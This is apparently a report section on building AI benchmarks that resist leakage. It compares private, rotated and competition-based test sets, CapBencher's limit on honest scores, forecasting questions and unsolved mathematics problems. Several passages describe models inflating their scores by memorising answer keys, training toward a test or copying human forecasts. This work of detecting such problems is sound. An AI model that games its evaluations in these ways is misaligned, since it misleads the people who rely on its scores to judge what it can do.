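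Separating the staff who run a benchmark from those who sell training data is harder in a small organisation. A staff of a few dozen may include only two or three people who understand the benchmark well enough to build it, test models on it and discuss it with a client. Not selling training data at all is simpler for such an organisation.

Publishing an error rate is affordable, but Epoch AI's early figure shows how misleading one can be. A better method is to have two people check the same items without seeing each other's notes. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, an estimate of the total is

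$$\frac{a\times b}{c}$$

Suppose two reviewers check 60 problems. One finds eight errors and the other finds six, two of which the first also found. Together they have found 12 different errors, but the formula estimates that there are 24, because such a small overlap means that both reviewers miss a lot. The estimate is rough with so few errors in common, and it will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. Even so, it would have warned Epoch AI about undiscovered errors, which a single review could not do.

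The cost of checking questions depends on the subject. According to a comment on LessWrong, Epoch AI's job adverts for FrontierMath offered $300 to $1,000 for writing a problem. If checking a problem cost as much as writing one, reviewing 60 problems twice would cost $36,000 to $120,000. Even the lower figure is about half of the $70,000 grant Epoch AI received to improve FrontierMath. Questions that an expert can check in ten minutes would cost far less to review.

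An organisation can also let outside auditors read its private items if they promise to keep them secret. The SAT has similar arrangements. Truong and colleagues describe continual outside review in which testing specialists monitor how individual questions perform and whether the test is fair to different groups. An auditor of an AI benchmark could check a random sample of items and graders, rerun a few models, and read the contracts with AI companies, since the questions themselves would not reveal a conflict of interest.

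Each auditor is one more person who could leak the items, though a sample of 30 exposes only a small part of a large benchmark. In specialised fields, it may be hard to find experts who did not help write the test and do not work for an AI company. Epoch AI is also legally required to get OpenAI's written permission before showing the FrontierMath problems to anyone else. A sponsor that owns a benchmark can therefore prevent an independent audit of it. An organisation that agrees to build a benchmark on these terms should at least insist on the right to choose its own auditors.

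Refusing money from AI companies removes the most obvious conflict, but a small organisation may then be unable to build the benchmark. A reader on LessWrong estimated from the job adverts that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, although OpenAI commissioned 300. Epoch AI's largest grant in 2024 was $4.1 million for all its work, so the benchmark could have used a tenth to a half of that.

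In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, more than ten times the highest estimate of what FrontierMath cost, so Epoch AI could now probably pay for its next mathematics benchmark without an industry sponsor. A new organisation with a budget of $1 million could not, but it might still take a company's money for a benchmark, provided it kept ownership of the items and gave the company no more access than it gave the company's competitors.

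## Partial release, and benchmarks with no answers to leak

An organisation that owns its benchmark items can publish some and withhold the rest, or publish everything after a delay. It can also ask questions that nobody can answer yet. These designs ease the conflict between openness and secrecy, but they require money or time, or reduce precision.

### Private items and a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. A forecaster with a coding test, for example, would hide the tasks and graders but publish the skills the test covers, the rules for choosing tasks, the settings for each run, and evidence that models that score higher also do better at real programming work.

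The College Board's studies of SAT scores and later university grades are evidence of this kind, and they also cover different demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets another precedent with its Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them under the same conditions on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. It then publishes detailed reports on how often each algorithm wrongly matches two different people or fails to match two images of the same person, and whether these errors vary between demographic groups.

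A forecasting organisation would find it harder to keep its items secret than either institution does. Truong and colleagues point out that students remember little of an exam, whereas every API call gives the developer an exact copy of the question. NIST avoids this because companies hand over their software, which most leading AI developers refuse to do. NIST is also trusted as a government agency with no commercial stake in the results, and a small nonprofit can't earn the same trust just by publishing its methods.

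*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, follows much the same plan. It keeps the scored items private, but is releasing 10 to 20 sample grammar items per language that were never used in the live test, and a simplified version of the testing software is planned. The paper argues that another team could build a comparable test from the published method. This would be a useful check, because leakage or a faulty answer key could not easily explain similar results on new items.

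They also argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items, because the AI judges were compared with professional annotators. That comparison does not justify so much trust. Epoch AI had publicly described its expert review of FrontierMath and still had to correct or remove 42% of the problems. Publishing the design lets outsiders judge whether a test measures the right thing, but not whether a particular answer is correct.

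Test logs can also leak a benchmark's questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that tested small language models on hard science problems from a restricted benchmark. The researchers stored only a code computed from each prompt, not the questions themselves. But when they scanned the models' outputs for fragments of the questions before release, they found 5,669 matches across 198 files, because the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning. They decided to release the derived data openly and the raw outputs only to people who accept the benchmark's access terms. A forecasting organisation could release its own test data under the same arrangement.

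### Public, semi-private and private sets

An organisation can also publish part of its benchmark and keep the rest private. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC Prize's visual puzzles, a model has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark has public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one public, one semi-private and one private, as eWeek reports.

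ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set and requires zero data retention from every company involved. It uses the private set for its competition.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can prepare more easily for the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when models master both sets.

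Chance alone can produce a large gap when the sets are small. If a model has the same true accuracy *p* on two sets of *n* independent items, the gap between its scores will stay below

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

about 95% of the time. With 300 items in each half and an accuracy of 50%, this is 0.08, so only a gap of more than about eight points stands out. The table gives the threshold for other sizes.

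| Items in each half | Threshold at 50% accuracy | Threshold at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 120 | 13 points | 8 points |
| 300 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 1,200 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points | 1 point |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. An uneven split also makes a gap harder to detect. If an organisation with 600 items published 60 and kept 540 private, only a gap of more than about 13 points would stand out at 50% accuracy. Sixty items may be enough to show readers what the test is like, but they are too few to detect leaks reliably.

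ARC Prize accepts a new open-source entry on ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. With 120 independent tasks in each set, an honest entry with a true accuracy of 50% on both would fail that rule by chance nearly two times in three. ARC Prize has matched the average difficulty of the sets to within one percentage point, which may reduce chance differences, but an entry can still happen to do better on the puzzles in one set.

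An organisation can check whether the two halves differ in difficulty by running models that predate the release on both. If those models score three points higher on the public half, about three points of a newer model's gap between the halves are probably not due to leakage.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warns of another problem with matching the two halves closely, which is that models can do well on private tasks by training on similar public ones. ARC Prize's software sends each grid as numbers and does not mention ARC or colours, yet the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC material, though not that it had seen any private tasks. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this raised its score or whether Google had done it deliberately.

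As with GSM8K and GSM1k, training of this kind can raise both scores equally. A private set less like the public one might reveal the training, but a gap between the two scores could also mean that the private tasks were harder.

### Samples that do not count

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark split by project. The 91 scored tasks belong to four simulated business projects, and Artificial Analysis keeps all of their instructions, input files and marking schemes private. It has published a fifth project, now called AA-Briefcase-Lite, which does not affect the scores. Readers can open that project's files and see how models' work was graded. They can also read the grading prompts and download the software that runs the agents.

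This exposes none of the scored tasks to the public, but Artificial Analysis had to build a whole project that produces no official result. The public project also cannot be used to detect leaks, because it is about due diligence and the scored projects cover other kinds of work, such as data science and product management. Because tasks within a project share files and background, 91 tasks provide less information than 91 unrelated ones would.

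*QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, gives outsiders more access by letting people who accept its terms use most of the benchmark themselves. The software encrypts the stored answers, and anyone who uses an AI model as a grader must run it locally or through an API whose provider guarantees not to train on the inputs. To appear on the leaderboard, researchers must also submit their model for a test on a hidden set. An organisation that copied this could let others do much of the routine testing and spend its own budget on checking the scores that matter most.

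### Replacing items and releasing the old ones

Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden items regularly, because every test exposes them again. The organisation can publish items after retiring them. Outsiders can then check the answers and rerun the items on models that are still available, but by then forecasters may have relied on the scores for years.

Suppose an organisation has 600 items and replaces 150 of them every year, so that each stays in use for four years. If the new items are ten points easier than those they replace, the overall score rises by 2.5 points even if models have not improved. To correct for this, the organisation has to run some of the same models on the outgoing and incoming items. An item that leaks in its first year can also distort scores for another three.

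Buying 150 new problems a year would cost $45,000 at the lowest price Epoch AI reportedly offered FrontierMath's writers, and over $1.1 million at the Tier 4 price.

LiveCodeBench avoids most of this drawback by collecting new problems from programming contests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels it a legacy test. New problems can keep out memorised answers, but the benchmark can still saturate if the contests don't get harder as fast as models improve.

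ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with games. This makes preparation for the old puzzles less useful, but scores on the games cannot be compared with earlier scores.

Some evidence suggests that reusing test items does less harm than people feared. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites research on ImageNet, which had been reused for years. When researchers tested the same models on new images, the ranking was remarkably similar. This is more reassuring to someone choosing the best model than to a forecaster, because a ranking can stay the same even if every score is inflated. The ImageNet models also had not trained on text from much of the web.

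### Testing everyone at once

Sculley and colleagues propose relying on competitions, in which many independent teams attempt the same new task during a fixed period. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model. Researchers could not then repeat an old test exactly, but they could repeat the procedure with new tasks. Sculley and colleagues work for Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the proposal.

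ARC Prize's 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams, who saw their scores on a semi-private set while they worked. The organisers scored the final entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed (ARC Prize, 2025). This limited how much teams could inflate their scores by submitting repeatedly and keeping the best result, as they can on a live leaderboard. The contest also produced far more attempts at elicitation than the organisers' own staff could have made.

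The winning entry scored 24% on the private set, at $0.20 per task. Around the same time, Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with extra software from the company Poetiq, at $31 per task, according to Chollet and colleagues. The two results are not directly comparable, because the competition had tight computing limits and required open-source solutions. But a forecaster who followed only the competition would have badly underestimated what AI could do. A competition with such terms could measure leading developers' best models only if the developers accepted them.

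New tasks can leak as well. In a Kaggle competition to find signs of extraterrestrial intelligence in radio signals, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so teams could work out the answers without analysing the signals. In an earthquake prediction competition, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the hidden test data.

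Competition scores are also hard to compare across rounds because the tasks change, and a forecaster needs to track progress over time. The organisation could enter the same open-weight model in every round as a reference. If the model's score fell from 40% to 30%, the new tasks would probably be harder, since the model had not changed. The reference would become less useful as the leading models improved, because tasks that are hard for an old model may all be easy for them.

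### A limit on honest scores

In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) propose publishing a benchmark in a form that reveals when a model has learned the answer key. They change each question so that it has several correct answers, choose one of those answers at random, and publish only that answer.

Take a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. The modified question tells the model to solve the problem and then add either 1 or −1 at random, so 41 and 43 are both correct. The benchmark's maker picks 43 and puts it in the public key. A model that solves the problem has no way of knowing which number the maker picked, so it matches the key half the time. With *L* equally likely answers per question, the best average score a model can expect without access to the key is

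$$\frac{1}{L}$$

or 50% with two answers and 25% with four. A model can exceed the limit slightly through luck. On a 300-item test with a 50% limit, a score of 55% or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, even for a model that could solve every problem.

Anyone can run such a benchmark, grade the results and check the answer key for errors. If the published answer is 43 and a mathematician gets 57, at least one of those answers is wrong.

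Ishida and colleagues deliberately trained several open models on modified benchmarks, including the answer keys, and the models' scores rose above the limit. They also tested whether the method could detect selection by repeated testing. They had a program combine three models that each scored about 40% on a modified set of school mathematics problems, and gave it only the overall score of each combination, never the answers. The program eventually produced a model that scored 56.5%.

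The limit catches some kinds of contamination better than others. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the problems and has memorised the published answers to a share *c*. If its wrong answers never match the key, it will score

$$c+(1-c)\frac{p}{2}$$

A model that could solve every problem would need to recall 10% of the published answers to score 55%. That share rises to 25% for a model with a true accuracy of 80%, and to 44% for one with a true accuracy of 40%. The alarm is therefore least sensitive on hard tests, which forecasters value most because models have not yet mastered them.

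Undetected contamination can also inflate accuracy estimates more than it would on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 40% and has memorised 22.5% of the answers. It would score 53.5% on an ordinary test and 38% on the modified test, well below the limit. Without memorisation, a correct answer matches the modified test's key only half the time, so a forecaster would double the 38% and estimate the model's true accuracy at 76%.

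The organisation can guard against this because it still has the original answers. It can ask the question without the random step and grade the response privately, so a memorised 43 would be marked wrong. Ishida and colleagues also suggest checking for partial contamination through a trusted evaluator with limited access to the true answers. With either check, outsiders again have to trust somebody's private grading.

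Randomness also makes the scores less precise. Ishida and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of an estimated score rises from 1.1 to 2.7 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 0.3 to 1.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To regain the original precision, the maker would need about six times as many items on GSM8K and 16 times as many on MMLU. That may be affordable for short questions, but hardly for problems that cost thousands of dollars each. The method also does not detect training toward the test, because a model that has become better at similar problems still has to guess which answer the maker picked.

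### Questions about future events

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking about events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which software collects questions from nine sources every night. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are. The software generates others by filling in templates from databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

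Every two weeks the software draws 1,000 questions, balanced across sources and topics, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts. The short deadline and large number of questions make it impractical for people to answer by hand. Each database question requires forecasts for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead.

The score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

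$$(f-o)^2$$

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast averages 0.21, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.30, so a model gets the best average by reporting what it believes.

Some questions take years to resolve. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 will not get its final score until 2034, when the model will be mostly of historical interest. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores the model's forecast against the crowd's forecast from the previous day. This interim score rewards agreement with the crowd, which may be wrong.

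Each round has new questions, so a model might score better only because the period was easier to predict. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench now adjusts for difficulty and converts the result to a scale on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this makes the comparison between models and people partly an extrapolation, because superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and today's models answer different ones. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

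Good Judgment also points out that developers now know what kinds of database questions to expect. They cannot train on the answers, but they can train on past values of the same statistics. Some of that training would improve a model's forecasting in general, and some would help only with ForecastBench's templates.

Models can also copy people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may find market odds through a search engine or in its training data. Matching human accuracy would then be weak evidence of the model's own judgement.

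A leaderboard can also encourage gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. A model that answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that answers as if one candidate were certain to win gets either 0, which is perfect, or 1. Its average score is worse, but it has an even chance of first place. Paleka and colleagues warn that a benchmark can reward this strategy even though the Brier score favours honest forecasts on average. An organisation can discourage it by spreading questions over unrelated topics and averaging results over many rounds.

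A shorter wait usually means fewer questions or a narrower range of them. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports on three weekly rounds of FutureX, another live test, which had 74, 68 and 63 events and released results after about two weeks. In a round of that size, the accuracy of a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of about six percentage points.

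ForecastBench's subject matter is also limited. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises it for including questions of little practical relevance, such as chess players' ratings. ForecastBench measures only how well models predict events, so a forecasting organisation that wants to know when AI will be able to do laboratory work or write software needs another test.

### Why tests on past events leak

Waiting for events to happen is inconvenient, so many researchers ask models about events that have already happened. They choose events from after the model's training data ends and give the model only information from before the event. Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answers still reach the model.

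Sometimes a question's presence in the test reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who tests a model on that question in 2025 must already know the answer. The queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer can only be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

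Leaking the answers to 10% of a benchmark's questions can matter. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on the unleaked questions and answers the leaked ones perfectly, its overall score improves to 0.18. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* reports scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5 on the same set of questions, a smaller gap than the improvement from the leak.

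Questions that researchers generate from old news have another weakness. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a question can hint at its own answer. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such shortcuts.

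Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The pages may have been old, but the search engine had probably ranked them using what people found important later. Other pages had the wrong date or had changed since publication.

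A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when prompted with the statement that its knowledge extended to that month. Paleka and colleagues could not rule out a lucky guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting.

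They suggest using the model's release date as the cutoff and including only questions that could have been settled either way by the time of the test. They also suggest searching a fixed archive of pages with reliable dates. These measures remove the most obvious leaks but leave fewer questions.

Automation could at least reduce the work of producing questions about the future. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that generated 1,499 questions but could settle them only several months later. The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions were clear and verifiable, and that the system settled about 95% correctly.

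Simulation removes the wait for real events to happen. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and compete for territory. A model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicts, for instance, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The software then plays the game forward and scores the forecast. It can also change one fact, such as a civilisation's form of government, and replay the game to test whether the model predicts the effect, a test that is rarely possible with real events.

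It is uncertain how far skill at forecasting Freeciv games carries over to the real world. Across 30 models, the simulation's ranking correlated at 0.43 with ForecastBench's ranking on database questions and at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the simulation may measure general ability as much as forecasting. Its questions also came from only 11 games, so many of them depend on the same events. Lee and colleagues present the simulation as a complement to real questions, not a substitute.

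### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved mathematics problems have no answer key to leak, and nobody has to wait for an event to score the answers. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems in his online catalogue, picking those he considered both important and difficult. Epoch AI publishes the problems and all the code, so outsiders can run the test and check a Lean proof without trusting Epoch AI's judgement.

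They still have to trust the translation of each problem into Lean, because a mistake could turn a famous open problem into an easy one. A Google project had already translated 50 of the 68, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the rest. Epoch AI considers these statements fairly simple but warns that they may contain errors and is looking for more experts to review them.

This design protects a problem only until someone solves it. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff and to compare all models on the rest. For example, the five problems that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's own attempts would not count for a model trained after their solutions came out.

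Excluding solved problems also makes it harder to measure progress. If GPT-6 Astra solves a problem and Epoch AI publishes the solution, that problem can no longer be used to compare Astra with later models. Astra then scores zero on the remaining problems because the ones it solved have been removed. Epoch AI can still compare models that had the same problems available, or note when a new model fails at something an older one solved. But it cannot draw one continuous trend from the remaining problems.

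Lean also gives no credit for partial success, whereas graders on AA-Briefcase can reward part of a job. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 at its launch passed a larger share of individual checks than any other model, but it passed every check on only 3% of the tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 70% to 80% to 90% over two years, the chance of completing the proof rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. A forecaster who saw only the finished proofs might think that progress had suddenly sped up. Recording how far each failed attempt got would help, but someone would have to read and judge the unfinished proofs.

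### What each design solves

| Design | Problem it solves | Problem that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items, public design | Outsiders can judge what the test measures without seeing the items | Wrong answers in the key; exposure through APIs | In-house testing and studies of what scores predict |
| Matched public and private sets | Outsiders can inspect and run part of the test; a large gap can reveal memorised items | Training that raises both scores | Hundreds or thousands of items |
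| Public sample that does not count | Readers can see the format and grading without seeing scored items | No leak detection if the sample differs from the test | Items that produce no official score |
| Rotation and release of retired items | Leaks expire, and outsiders can eventually check old scores | Leaks while items are in use | New items every year and tests to link them |
| Competition on new tasks | No entrant has seen the answers in an earlier round | Leading developers may not take part | New tasks for each round and a weak link between rounds |
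| CapBencher | Anyone can run the test, and heavy memorisation shows up as an impossible score | Light memorisation and training toward the test | Less precise scores, or several times as many items |
| Questions about future events | No answer exists when the model responds | Copied forecasts and familiar question types | Weeks to years of waiting; measures only forecasting |
| Simulated worlds | Answers arrive at once, and the tester can study rare events | Uncertain relevance to the real world | Building and running the simulation |
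| Unsolved mathematics problems | No answer key exists, and software can check a proof | Published solutions can enter training data | Few items, all-or-nothing scores, and items lost once solved |
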